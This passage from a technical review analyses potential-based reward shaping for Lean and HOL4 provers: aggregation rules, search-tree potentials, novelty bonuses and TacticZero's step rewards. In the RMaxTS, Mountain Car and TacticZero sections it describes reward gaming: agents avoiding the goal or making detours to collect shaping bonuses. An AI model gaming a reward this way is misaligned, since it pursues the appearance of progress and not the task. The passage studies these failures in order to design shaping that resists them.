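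Discounting by depth also differs from discounting by time. When a prover works on one goal at a time, time passes while the other goal waits. With γ = 0.9 and the potentials in the table, if the trainer computes F as above but discounts each reward by the time of the tactic call, the shaping rewards total 4.73 when the prover closes the base case first and 4.83 when it closes the base case last, instead of 5 in both cases. The task reward is the same for both orders, so the shaping reward alone makes closing the base case last score higher. To avoid this, the trainer can discount by depth, or it can use the full proof state and define its potential as the sum over all open goals. The second option counts the potentials of waiting goals at every step, so the ordinary telescoping sum applies.

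Another error can arise when the search stores equal goals only once, as Lample and colleagues' search does. Splitting p ∧ p leaves the goal p twice. If the code adds Φ(p) twice on arrival but subtracts it only once when the prover works on p, the total is off by Φ(p). The terms cancel only if the code counts p twice in both places or once in both.

### Counting the longest branch

AlphaProof and NanoProof use the minimum of the goals' values. Hubert and colleagues call the sum a natural alternative, but say that the minimum encourages the agent to split a goal into parts of similar difficulty. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Lean prover with the same rule. The prover gives an AND node the value of its hardest unsolved goal and counts solved goals as zero. Its model has 1.7 billion parameters, and it proves 79.9% of the miniF2F test theorems within 32 attempts.

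Each branch from the root to a closed goal is a connected path. With potentials along it, the return of every branch changes by −Φ(root), so the longest branch stays the longest. For this to work, the search has to add each goal's potential to that goal's own value before it takes the minimum:

$$V'(g)=\max_t\Bigl[-1-\Phi(g)+\gamma\min_{c}\bigl(\Phi(c)+V'(c)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here t ranges over the tactics for g, and c over the goals that t leaves. The minimum is zero if t closes g. Substituting V′ = V − Φ turns the bracket inside the minimum back into V(c), which recovers the original equation.

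Computing one shaping reward per tactic instead and adding it outside the minimum, as the sum rule does, causes problems. In a small example, tactic a leaves two goals that need 3 tactics each, and tactic b leaves one goal that needs 1 and another that needs 4. None of these goals splits further. Without shaping, and with γ = 1, a is worth −1 − 3 = −4 and b is worth −1 − 4 = −5, so a is better.

Let Φ equal minus the number of tactics left. Subtracting each goal's potential from its value then gives 0 for all four goals. With the summed potentials outside the minimum, a scores −1 − 6 + 0 = −7 and b scores −1 − 5 + 0 = −6, so the preference reverses even though the potential is exact. Each score is minus the total number of tactics in the proof. The shaping reward has replaced the longest-branch objective with the sum, which removes the incentive for balanced splits.

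A designer might try to repair this by using only the lowest potential among the new goals, still outside the minimum. With perfect potentials, the original values return. But suppose the potential of one of a's goals is −5 instead of −3. That goal's remaining value is then −3 + 5 = 2, the other's is 0, and a scores −1 − 5 + 0 = −6:

| How the potentials enter (−Φ(root) omitted) | Tactic a | Tactic b | Preferred |
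|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −4 | −5 | a |
| Sum of potentials, outside | −7 | −6 | b |
| Lowest potential, outside, all estimates correct | −4 | −5 | a |
| Lowest potential, outside, one of a's goals misjudged | −6 | −5 | b |
| Each goal's potential inside the minimum, whatever the estimates | −4 | −5 | a |

Any error in the fourth row makes the sum too low, because the lowest potential and the lowest remaining value may belong to different goals. Tactics that leave one goal don't have this error, so this version discourages splitting whenever the estimates for the new goals are uneven.

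Correct shaping can still disrupt a search that compares the values of different goals, as in the VERITAS example. Wang and colleagues' search prioritizes harder goals at an AND node. With perfect potentials, tactic b's two goals both have a shaped value of 0, so these values don't show which goal needs four tactics. The search has to add each goal's potential back before choosing.

Training data selection has a similar weakness. Late in training, Wang and colleagues keep at most two successful attempts per theorem, those with the smallest absolute root values. Their system uses no shaping reward. If it did, and the root had potential −7, three proofs with longest branches of 4, 6 and 7 tactics would have shaped root values of 3, 1 and 0. The filter would discard the shortest proof, because the constant shift preserves the ranking by value but not by absolute value.

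### Multiplying chances of success

Lample and colleagues treat a goal's value as the probability that the prover can solve it. They multiply the values of sibling goals, assuming "for simplicity" that the goals are independent. In their illustration, a tactic leaves two goals. The search has already reduced the first to two subgoals, one solved and one with an estimated 0.1 chance of being solved. The second goal has a 0.4 chance. The simulation passes back (1 × 0.1) × 0.4 = 0.04. An earlier simulation through the same tactic had passed back 0.5, so the tactic's average value is now 0.27.

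Adding potentials outside the product of the goals' values misranks tactics even more readily than adding them outside a minimum. Suppose one tactic leaves a single goal with a 0.6 chance of being proved, and another leaves two goals with chances of 0.5 each. The first tactic is better, since the second has only a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of success. But if the potentials equal these chances, the goals' remaining values are 0, and the tactics score 0.6 and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. The second tactic scores higher because its probabilities are added when they should be multiplied, so splitting a goal creates reward.

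A *multiplicative potential* avoids this. Give each goal a positive number Ψ(g), and multiply the value of a tactic by the factor

$$M(g)=\frac{\prod_{c\in C(g)}\Psi(c)}{\Psi(g)}.$$

In any finished proof, the Ψ value of every goal except the root appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. A tactic that closes a goal leaves no new goals, so its numerator is an empty product, which is 1. The factors for the whole proof therefore multiply to 1/Ψ(root). Taking logarithms, with Φ = log Ψ, gives the sum rule without discounting. Ψ must be positive even for goals that look hopeless, because the search divides by it.

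A search that only picks the best tactic can safely use logarithms, because the tactic with the highest chance of success also has the highest logarithm. Averaging the logarithms, however, can change which tactic ranks first. Suppose one tactic leads to a goal with a 0.4 chance of success. After another tactic, the model's next choice is equally likely to lead to a goal with a 0.9 chance or one with a 0.1 chance. The second tactic is better because it succeeds half the time, but its average natural logarithm is (−0.11 − 2.30)/2 = −1.20, compared with −0.92 for the first. A learner that maximises the average logarithm therefore picks the worse tactic. The logarithm of an average is higher than the average of the logarithms unless all the values are equal, and the gap is largest for risky tactics.

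Using actual outcomes makes the problem worse. A failed attempt has value 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so any policy that ever fails has an expected logarithm of minus infinity. The multiplicative form has neither problem, because it still averages probabilities. If the goals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 have Ψ values of 0.8 and 0.2, their shaped values are 1.125 and 0.5. Multiplying each by its own Ψ recovers 0.9 and 0.1, which still average 0.5. Lample and colleagues' tactic values are averages over simulations, so a designer who wants logarithms should take them after averaging.

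Shaping also preserves any errors in the product rule. If two goals depend only on the same lemma, and the model has a 0.5 chance of proving it, the chance of proving both goals is also 0.5, but the product rule gives 0.25. A search using that rule would wrongly prefer a tactic that leaves one goal with a 0.4 chance of being proved. Neutral shaping doesn't correct this error because it preserves the ranking under the chosen rule, even when that differs from the ranking by true chances.

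A learned estimate of progress is more useful to such a search than a crude one. Lample and colleagues replaced the learned estimate for unsolved goals with a constant 0.5, so that a partial proof with n unsolved goals was worth 0.5ⁿ. The logarithm of that value is proportional to n, so the estimate only counts unsolved goals. The share of Metamath test theorems proved within eight attempts fell from 57.4% to 52.2%. On a set of mathematical identities, the share proved at least once during training fell from 78.1% to 65.6%. They ran each evaluation only once and tested search guidance rather than shaping rewards, but the results suggest that a potential that only counts goals leaves out useful information.

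### The general rule, and goals with no separate values

The three cases have the same structure. Let $f_t$ be the rule that turns the values of the goals left by tactic t into a value for t, including any task reward and discount. The original and shaped values are

$$
\begin{aligned}
V(g)&=\max_t f_t\bigl(V(c_1),\ldots,V(c_n)\bigr),\\
V'(g)&=\max_t f_t\bigl(V'(c_1)+\Phi(c_1),\ldots,V'(c_n)+\Phi(c_n)\bigr)-\Phi(g).
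\end{aligned}
$$

In a finite tree, one can work upwards from the closing tactics and check that V′ = V − Φ at every goal, so shaping leaves the ranking of tactics unchanged, as on a single path. This holds for any $f_t$, including the product, provided each potential is added to its goal's value before $f_t$ combines the values. A designer can always move the potentials outside a sum, but can in general move them outside a minimum only when every goal left by the tactic has the same potential.

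The rule assumes that each goal has its own value, but goals that share a metavariable do not. In the earlier proof of 2 ≤ 5 by transitivity, ?z ≤ 5 has no correct value until the prover chooses ?z, so there are no separate values to combine by sum, minimum or product. The goals 2 ≤ ?z, ?z ≤ 5 and ?z : ℕ have to form one node with one potential.

Suppose the original goal has potential −3, for three remaining tactics, and the search uses the sum rule with γ = 1. Choosing 3 leaves the goals 2 ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ 5, each with potential −1, so the shaping reward is −2 + 3 = +1. Choosing 7 leaves 2 ≤ 7 and the false goal 7 ≤ 5. If the false goal has potential −20, the tactic that produced it receives a shaping reward of −21 + 3 = −18.

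Provers differ in how they group goals into nodes. NanoProof merges sibling goals that share a metavariable. Wang and colleagues split a set of goals only when none of them contains an unresolved metavariable, so a single metavariable can keep unrelated goals in the same node. Under the minimum rule, the grouping changes the task reward itself. If two unrelated goals need three tactics each, the longest branch is 3 when the search separates them and 6 when they share a node, because the prover then has to apply all six tactics along a single branch. Shaping is neutral in either system, but only with respect to that system's own grouping of goals.

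## Does a potential over the whole search tree restore policy invariance?

A potential over the whole search tree does restore policy invariance, and the proof of this takes only a few lines. The guarantee applies to the probability of finding a proof by searching within a given budget, which can rank two models differently from their probability of success in a single attempt. The drawback is that a failed search loses all the reward it collected for progress.

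### The search as a decision process

The search-level process has these parts:

- A state is the search tree together with the budget spent so far. The tree contains every goal reached, every tactic tried there and Lean's response, including errors.
- An action is a choice of a goal in the tree and a tactic to run on it.
- In a transition, Lean runs the tactic, the prover adds the result to the tree, and the budget spent rises by one call.
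- The reward is 1 for the call that completes a proof of the theorem and 0 for every other call.
- The episode ends with a finished proof or when the budget runs out.

With the whole search tree as the state, proof search is an ordinary MDP, because Lean's response depends only on the goal, the tactic and any metavariables involved, and the tree contains all of these. A tactic that leaves several goals still leads to a single next tree, so the shaping reward needs no special rule for sums, minimums or products. If the prover requests several tactics at once, the action is the whole batch, which also leads to a single next tree.

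With a potential over the whole search tree, backtracking no longer breaks the sequence of states. In the search for `weaken`, `left` leads from the tree {root} to the tree {root, x}, and `right` leads from {root, x} to {root, x, y}. No state can recur, because the state includes the budget spent, which increases even when a tactic is repeated and fails again.

Let $S_0, \ldots, S_N$ be the states of one complete search, and let Φ be any function of the state that is zero whenever the search ends. Then

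$$
\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1})-\Phi(S_t)\bigr)=\gamma^N\Phi(S_N)-\Phi(S_0)=-\Phi(S_0).
$$

For a given theorem, every prover starts from the same state, with nothing tried. The expected shaped return of any combination π of tactic policy and search controller is therefore J(π) − E[Φ(S₀)], so shaping preserves the ranking of these combinations. The 1999 theorem also applies at each decision, giving Q′ = Q\* − Φ(S) for every choice of goal and tactic, so shaping changes neither the best tactic nor the best goal to work on next.

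The tree is a record of what the prover has done, and researchers have used such records in potentials before. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Okudo and Yamada, 2021) lets the potential depend on the list of states an agent has visited and derives the same cancellation. Its potential is a constant times the number of subgoals reached, and people choose the subgoals. In two navigation tasks and a robot picking task, agents learned faster with this potential than without shaping. Okudo and Yamada also tried a potential that is high only in the subgoal states, and it worked poorly. Shaping subtracts that potential as soon as the agent leaves a subgoal state, whereas the count stays up. Their derivation sums over infinitely many steps, so it has no final term. A prover with a limited budget does have one, and has to set the final potential to zero.

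### Charging for jumps as a special case

The earlier repair, which charges the prover for each jump, is a potential of this kind. Add the current goal to the state, meaning the goal that the last tactic produced, and let the potential of the state be that goal's own potential φ. A tactic that runs on any goal in the tree and produces v then has the shaping reward

$$
\gamma\varphi(v)-\varphi(\text{current goal}).
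$$

This repaired reward applies when the code records a jump as part of the next call. If the code records jumps as separate steps, a jump is an action that changes only the current goal.

In this version, a state can recur if jumps use no budget, since the prover can move from x to the root and back without changing the tree. The shaping rewards for the two jumps cancel at γ = 1, so the recurrence is harmless. The guarantee follows from the connected sequence of states and the zero potential at the end, so it holds even when states repeat.

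### Choosing what the potential measures

Any function of the tree preserves the ranking, but some functions give a learner much better information than others. Take the familiar potentials, 0.2 for the root, 0.6 for x and 0.5 for y, and add one more call to the search. After `left`, the prover tries `exact h` on x and fails. Suppose the estimate for a goal takes account of the tactics that have failed there, and this failure lowers x to 0.1. Four potentials then behave as follows:

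- The current goal's potential is the special case just described.
- The best goal so far is the highest estimate that any goal in the tree has ever had.
- The root value is the highest present estimate among the root and the goals below it. The root keeps its own 0.2 to represent the tactics not yet tried there.
- The goal count is 0.1 for each new goal.

With γ = 1, these are the shaping rewards, leaving out the task reward of 1 for the proof:

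| Call | Current goal | Best goal so far | Root value | Goal count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `left`, reaching x | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| `exact h` on x, fails | −0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| `right`, reaching y | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| `exact h` on y, finishes | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Total | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Each total is the negative of the starting tree's potential, and the direct proof has the same totals. The differences are in which call gets the credit.

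A single overestimate can distort a potential based on the best goal so far. Because x once had an estimate of 0.6, reaching y or any other goal with an estimate below 0.6 earns nothing. The goal count avoids this problem, but it gives `left` and `right` equal credit. It would also reward adding a useless hypothesis to make a goal formally new, at least until the end of the search.

The root value handles this search best. It falls when x turns out to be a dead end, and `right` then earns the same +0.3 as in the direct proof. The loss of 0.4 falls on `exact h`, the call that exposed the dead end, even though it was a sensible test. If the estimates were accurate and the test was the best available call, its gains when it succeeded would balance such losses on average.

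When a tactic leaves several goals, the prover has to combine their estimates on the way up to the root, for example by taking the minimum or the product. A poor rule makes the potential less informative but can't change which search policy is best. Keeping the root value up to date takes little computation, because a tactic call changes only the values on the path from its goal to the root.

### A novelty bonus without its correction

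The goal count resembles a reward used by the 7-billion-parameter Lean prover described in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024). On each expansion, the prover's tree search, RMaxTS, chooses a node, and the model writes the rest of the proof from there. Lean checks the text, and the search adds the accepted tactics before the first error to the tree as a path of nodes. The expansion earns a bonus of 1 if it adds any new nodes, however many, and 0 otherwise.

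At γ = 1, this bonus is the change in a potential Φ, the number of expansions so far that have added a node. Each such expansion raises Φ by 1, and every other expansion leaves it unchanged. The tree alone doesn't determine Φ, because one expansion can add several nodes, but a counter in the state does.

This fact offers less reassurance than it seems to. If the state records the whole history of a search, *any* reward $F_t$ can take the potential form. Start with Φ = 0 for the empty history, and after each step set

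$$
\Phi(h_{t+1})=\frac{F_t+\Phi(h_t)}{\gamma}.
$$

Then γΦ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t) equals $F_t$ at every step. Even the faulty reward that gives no shaping reward for jumps fits this form. It misleads the prover because the final potential still includes the surplus from detours. With a potential over full histories, policy invariance therefore depends entirely on requiring the final potential to be zero.

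Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) make a similar observation in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, but derive it differently. They define the potential as minus the discounted bonuses still to come and find that any bonus already has the potential-based form at every step except the last. They therefore give the bonuses as usual and subtract the discounted total on the final step. This works for any bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions, including a bonus for new nodes.

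RMaxTS has no such subtraction, so if a developer used its bonus as a training reward, a prover could get more reward by avoiding a proof than by finishing one. Suppose the budget allows ten expansions and each can add a node. A prover that finishes on the third expansion gets 1 for the proof and 3 in bonuses, for a total of 4, while one that avoids finishing and keeps adding nodes gets 10. With the subtraction, the first gets 1 and the second gets 0.

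However, RMaxTS uses its bonus only to choose where to expand next, not in training, and the search stops at the first proof. For each branch, it averages the bonuses from past expansions and gives recent ones more weight, so a result from 100 visits ago counts about 37% as much as the latest one. A subtraction at the end would come too late to affect any of these choices.

On the miniF2F test set, with 16 runs of 6,400 samples each, the prover solved 62.7% of theorems with RMaxTS, 61.1% with tree search but no bonus, and 60.2% when the model wrote whole proofs without tree search. The bonus seems to help only when recent results count for more, since the prover solved 60.7% with the bonus and ordinary averaging. These gaps are small, as 1.6 percentage points is about four theorems.

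*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) extends the correction so that it can subtract each bonus earlier, for example a fixed number of steps after the agent receives it. Subtracting a bonus immediately cancels it, while waiting until the end lets the agent follow the bonuses for longest. With discounting, however, the amount subtracted grows with the delay. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 500-step search requires subtracting about 151 on the last step.

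### What shaping preserves

The invariance proof makes no assumption about how a prover chooses its actions. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of tactic policies under a given controller even if, like most, they take only one goal as input. But the policies are ranked by how well the search succeeds with that controller and within a particular budget.

Consider two tactic policies. P makes the same attempt every time the prover returns to the theorem, and that attempt succeeds on half of all theorems. Q varies its attempts, and each has an independent 0.3 chance of success on any theorem. Their success rates depend on the number of attempts:

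| Attempts per theorem | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.76 |

If every theorem has a starting potential of 0.2 and γ is 1, the shaped scores with four attempts are 0.30 for P and 0.56 for Q. Q leads by 0.26, the same as without shaping. With one attempt, P leads by 0.20 with or without shaping.

So a potential over the tree cannot make training under a four-attempt search favour the policy that is best at single attempts. A developer who trains with such a search and then releases the model without the search may end up with policy Q when P would have been better. The task reward alone produces this mismatch, so shaping is not the cause.

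Such reversals do not always occur in practice. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, the model after reinforcement learning proved a larger share of theorems than its supervised predecessor at every tested budget from 32 samples per theorem (50.0% against 48.2%) to 16 × 6,400 (60.2% against 57.4%).

### What the guarantee costs

Suppose a search reaches y and then runs out of time. With the root value as the potential, it receives 0.3 for reaching y and loses 0.5 at the end, for a total of −0.2. A search that never gets beyond the root also totals −0.2. All failed searches for a theorem therefore have the same total when γ = 1, just as they did under the sparse task reward. As with whole proofs, the potential has no effect unless the trainer scores each call separately.

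Scoring each call separately has limited benefit when training uses full returns. At γ = 1, each call's return is again the task reward minus the potential of the state before the call. If `left` and `right` both start from {root} and both searches time out, each call has a return of −0.2, although only `right` made real progress. The potential then serves only as a *baseline*, an amount subtracted so that scores vary less.

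The progress signal reaches the learner directly only if the learner evaluates a call before the search has ended, using an estimate of the next tree's value. For this case, Bahrpeyma reports Wiewiora's 2003 result that adding a shaping reward to Q-learning with a table of values produces the same updates as starting the table at the potential. A tree potential thus acts as a first guess at each tree's chance of success, and it can speed up learning only if that guess is better than the learner's own starting point.

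The estimate usually comes from a critic, a network that predicts returns. A critic whose only input is one goal cannot predict rewards that depend on the rest of the tree. Under the best-goal-so-far potential, `right` earns +0.3 at the root if the prover has not yet visited x and nothing if it has. If half of the searches visit x first, the critic's best prediction is 0.15, which is wrong by 0.15 every time. To predict more accurately, the critic also needs some summary of the tree, such as its current potential and the remaining budget.

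Subtracting the accumulated shaping reward at the end of an episode can also mislead a learner early in training. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues warn that an agent may at first learn to regard the last parts of an episode as bad. With the goal count, a search that has reached 30 new goals has 3.0 subtracted when it ends. The tactic that finishes the proof then receives 1 − 3 = −2, whereas a tactic that only finds another goal receives +0.1. Delaying the end does not help, since at least as much is subtracted at a time-out, but the learner has to discover this.

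A potential that depends on the remaining budget spreads the repayment out. Suppose each call on y has a 0.5 chance of finishing the proof, and the potential is the chance of finishing in the calls that remain:

| Calls left | Potential | Shaping reward if the next call fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

The total repayment is still 0.875, but no large separate deduction remains for the time-out. The potential reaches zero by itself.

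Evidence from outside theorem proving suggests that repayment can seriously handicap long searches. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. They compared an ordinary novelty bonus with three corrected versions. One repaid the bonus at the end of the episode, one repaid it after a delay, and one shrank it to zero during training. None of the corrected versions outperformed the ordinary bonus, even though only they guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same.

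Forbes, Wang and colleagues then proposed a method that alters the bonus only when it would otherwise change which actions are best, according to the agent's value estimates. The method outperformed the ordinary bonus, but Bahrpeyma notes that its guarantee assumes training settles on stable policies. Its bonuses need not sum to a constant, so later ones need not fully cancel earlier ones. None of these studies includes a comparable experiment with a prover. Proof search differs in many ways from a game in which the agent must explore rooms, but long proof searches share the rare rewards and long episodes that Forbes, Wang and colleagues identify as the source of the difficulty.

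### Knowledge that outlasts a search

Setting the final potential to zero gives progress no value once the search is over. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object to taking back bonuses at the end of every episode because what an agent has learned in one episode may still help in the next.

Lidayan and colleagues use the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far. A policy in this MDP is a complete method of learning, because it specifies how to act after any sequence of observations. They prove that a bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning method unchanged if and only if it is a difference of potentials over the observation history.

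In one test, agents had ten pulls on two levers, one paying off 10% of the time and the other 90%, without knowing which was which. A training algorithm had to find a good strategy for such problems. It found the best strategy sooner when the potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid first. When that number was used directly as a bonus, the trained agents kept pulling the lever that paid first, even if it was the 10% lever.

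Proof search has a similar structure. The number of prover calls is limited, and the tactics that will work on the theorem are not known in advance. The search tree records the results so far, and the tactic policy and controller together determine how the prover uses them.

If the prover discards the search tree at the end, the knowledge in the tree has no further use in proving, so the final potential should be zero, which takes back the earlier shaping reward. The case for this is weaker if the prover stores lemmas for use in later theorems, because it then keeps some of what it gained from the search.

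In a second theorem for such cases, Lidayan and colleagues show that if a potential is bounded and never falls during training, the policies that maximize the shaped return eventually come arbitrarily close to optimal, even if the bonus is not taken back after each episode. For example, let the potential be the share of 1,000 chosen lemmas that the prover has proved so far, and let γ be 1. Once it has proved 990, the bonus can add at most 0.01 in total over all later episodes, so it can't make any policy look more than 0.01 better than it is.

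With γ below 1, the level of the potential matters as well as its growth. If the share of the list proved stays at c for an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to $(\gamma^N-1)c$, which depends on N and so favours short episodes. A designer can avoid this by setting the potential to minus the share still unproved, which rises to zero as the prover completes the list.

The number of distinct goals reached during training, n, would not satisfy the theorem as a potential, because Lean has no limit on the number of goals. The potential n/(n + 1,000) would satisfy it, because it never falls and is bounded by 1. It could still reward useless hypotheses for a long time before its increases became negligible.

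Lidayan and colleagues also tested a potential based on the highest value reached so far. They used the Mountain Car task, in which a weak car in a valley has to drive up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. When the car was rewarded directly for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward. Using the distance as an ordinary potential avoided that problem but did not speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far helped the car learn sooner and still preserved the best policy.

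The ordinary potential in Mountain Car resembles a prover's current-goal potential, which falls whenever the prover jumps away from a promising goal. The record high resembles the best goal so far. This modestly supports using potentials that don't penalize temporary retreats. The comparison is loose, because the record in Mountain Car lasted throughout training, and a measured distance can't be wrong in the way that the estimate for x was.

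### When the learner becomes part of the state

Enlarging the state until a theorem applies can make the theorem less useful. In an August 2026 review, Bahrpeyma warns that invariance in an enlarged process does not imply invariance in the original one. Bahrpeyma especially criticizes potentials that depend on the learner's internals, such as its network parameters, stored transitions or current policy. With such a potential, the process is well defined only if the state includes those internals, so the process differs between learners and keeps changing during training.

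The search tree passes this test. If two networks send the same tactic calls to Lean in the same order, they get the same tree, even if their parameters differ. The tree and the count of calls therefore belong to the task. In Bahrpeyma's terms, a fixed potential over such a state is ordinary static shaping in a larger process.

The first part of the warning still applies. The guarantee for the search-level process does not carry over to single attempts, as P and Q show.

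A potential computed by the learner's own critic is harder to use, because the same tree gets different values as the critic changes. The simplest fix is to use a frozen copy of the critic throughout each search. The shaping rewards then sum to minus the frozen critic's value for the starting tree. If the trainer compares searches that used different copies, it has to add that value back to each return.

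Many search controllers, including best-first ones, also use the learner's scores, so each update to the learner changes where the search goes next. If training updates only the tactic policy and treats the controller as part of the environment, that environment changes with the learner.

Suppose the controller makes four attempts at a theorem when the learner's scores are high and one when they are low. Early in training the scores are high, and Q is the better tactic policy, by 0.76 to 0.50. Later the scores fall, the controller makes only one attempt, and P is better, by 0.50 to 0.30. At each moment, a correct tree potential preserves the ranking under the current controller. It cannot keep Q the best policy once the number of attempts drops, even though the theorems and Lean have not changed.

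The search-level process avoids this by counting the controller's choices as the agent's actions, which gives four combinations. P scores 0.50 with either controller, while Q scores 0.30 with one attempt and 0.76 with four. Q with four attempts remains the best combination throughout training, and a fall in the learner's scores only moves the prover to a worse one. Shaping preserves this ranking, but the trainer must also credit the controller for its choices, or the prover can't learn that the extra attempts were worth making. If the trainer can't do that, freezing the scores the controller uses at least keeps the environment fixed while the tactic policy learns.

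## What have systems that treat the whole search as the state shown?

The invariance proof for search trees applies to any prover that fits the search-level process, but it does not show whether a learner can handle such a large state. The prover TacticZero uses nearly this state. Researchers in integer programming have tested the choice of state more directly, because their solvers also jump between the nodes of a search tree.

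### How TacticZero learns where to backtrack

In *TacticZero*, Wu, Walder and colleagues (2021) trained a prover for HOL4, a proof assistant related to Isabelle. The prover learns where to work next instead of following a fixed rule such as best-first search, and it jointly learns which tactic to run and which arguments to give it.

TacticZero organises its search around *fringes*. A fringe is a set of goals whose proofs would together finish the theorem. To prove p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q, the prover starts with a fringe that contains only the theorem. The tactic `rpt strip_tac` then leaves two goals, p ⇒ q ⇒ p (call it A) and p ⇒ q ⇒ q (call it B). A search with one detour could go as follows:

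| Call | Starts from | Tactic | New fringe | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F0: the theorem | `rpt strip_tac` | F1: A and B | +0.1 |
| 2 | F1 | `Induct_on` p, applied to A | F2: A with p true, A with p false, and B | +0.1 |
| 3 | F1 | `simp`, applied to A | F3: B | +0.2 |
| 4 | F3 | `simp`, applied to B | F4: empty | reward for the proof |

Call 3 backtracks because it starts from F1 even though F2 is newer. The state is the list of all fringes so far, so call 3 only adds F3 to the list, and each state still follows from the one before it.

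An action has four parts: a fringe, a goal in that fringe, a tactic and the tactic's arguments. A network scores how easy each goal looks, and a fringe's score is the sum of its goals' scores. The agent picks a fringe at random, with higher-scoring fringes more likely. It always works on the first goal in the fringe, because every goal in it needs a proof. It has nine tactics, whose arguments are earlier theorems or variables from the goal. The trainer adjusts these choices together to raise the discounted return at γ = 0.99, over searches of at most 50 calls.

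The list of fringes includes almost all of the search-level state. It omits the number of calls used, although the search ends after 50 calls. It also stays the same when a tactic is rejected, so it does not record the failure.

### TacticZero's step rewards are not potential-based

A proof earns 5 if the prover's past success rate on that theorem is above average and 15 otherwise. A failed search earns −5. Each call also earns 0.1 for producing new goals, 0.2 for closing a goal and −0.1 for any other outcome.

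If the step rewards came from a potential that is zero at the end, their discounted sum would be the same for every search on a given theorem. It isn't. The direct proof of p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q leaves out call 2, and the returns are:

| Reward for the proof | Step rewards | Direct proof | Proof with the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| 5 | Yes | 5.20 | 5.25 |
| 15 | No | 14.70 | 14.55 |
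| 15 | Yes | 15.00 | 14.95 |

(The calculation assumes that the last call earns only the reward for the proof.) When the proof is worth 5, the step rewards give the search with the detour a higher return. More generally, if the prover expects a return of G from its current state, a detour that produces new goals changes this to 0.1 + 0.99G, which is higher whenever G is below 10. Closing an easy goal on a branch that the prover will abandon earns 0.2, so it raises the return whenever G is below 20, which includes theorems worth 15.

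Wu and colleagues set the reward for failure at −5 to discourage progress that doesn't lead to a proof. This does make complete failure unattractive when a proof is available. A prover that produces new goals with all 50 calls but never finishes has a return of about 0.9, compared with more than 5 for a quick proof.

The penalty doesn't preserve the ranking of policies, though. Suppose one policy finds the direct proof 60% of the time and otherwise makes 50 calls that HOL4 rejects. A search with 50 rejected calls is worth about −7.0, so the policy's average return is about 0.3. A second policy that never proves anything but always produces new goals gets 0.9. Without the step rewards, the first policy would get 1.7 and the second −3.1. Subtracting the accumulated step rewards on the last call, as Forbes and colleagues do with novelty bonuses, would restore the correct order.

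It is hard to tell whether the trained prover exploited any of this. Its successful searches took 11.7 calls on average and its proofs contained 5.0 tactics, so more than half of the calls were not part of the proof. Ordinary trial and error would also produce extra calls, and Wu and colleagues did not compare their prover with one trained without step rewards.

### How much the learned backtracking helped

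Wu and colleagues collected 1,342 theorems from HOL4's core library and held back a fifth for testing. Given 10 seconds per theorem, TacticZero proved 132 of the 268 test theorems. HOL4 can also call three general-purpose automated provers, E, Vampire and Z3, which proved 68, 47 and 41 when given all available facts. With a learned filter for relevant facts, the three together proved 112. TacticZero proved 71 theorems that the other three missed, and missed 51 that they proved.

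This comparison favours TacticZero to some extent, because Wu and colleagues included only theorems that its nine tactics were known to be able to prove. The comparison of search controllers is more relevant to backtracking. Each controller used learned tactic and argument policies and had 50 calls. For breadth-first and depth-first search, the table gives the version that proved the most theorems:

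| Search controller | Theorems proved | Average calls per proof found | Average length of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice of fringe | 132 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Breadth-first | 116 | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| Always the newest fringe | 112 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| Depth-first | 96 | 9.7 | 6.2 |

A controller that always takes the newest fringe never backtracks. It keeps trying tactics at the same place until one works. A controller with learned backtracking proved 20 more theorems, a gain of 7.5 percentage points, and its proofs were shorter.

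I would expect the true advantage over fixed rules to be somewhat smaller.

The tactic policy was trained alongside the learned controller, so it may suit that controller better than the others. Breadth-first search was at a further disadvantage, because with 50 calls and two tactics per goal it could not find a proof longer than five tactics. Wu and colleagues give one result per controller, with no measure of how much that result would vary between training runs.

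### Branch and bound, with each node as a state

Integer programming looks for the cheapest solution to a set of linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. The standard method, *branch and bound*, first solves a relaxed problem that allows fractions. If the relaxed solution sets x to 2.6, the solver splits the problem in two, one part with x ≤ 2 and the other with x ≥ 3. It closes a node in any of three cases:

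- the relaxed problem has no solution;
- the relaxed solution already consists of whole numbers where required;
- the relaxed solution is worse than the *incumbent*, the best valid solution found so far.

The search ends when no open nodes remain. Researchers usually train a model to choose the variable to split on and use a fixed rule to choose the next node. The model corresponds to a prover's tactic policy, and the rule corresponds to its search controller.

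In 2020 and 2022, two groups proposed treating each node as a state with two successors, an arrangement called a *tree MDP*. The state contains the node's problem, its relaxed solution and the incumbent. If a node's value is minus the number of nodes that the solver will add below it, then

$$V(\text{node}) = -2 + V(\text{left child}) + V(\text{right child}).$$

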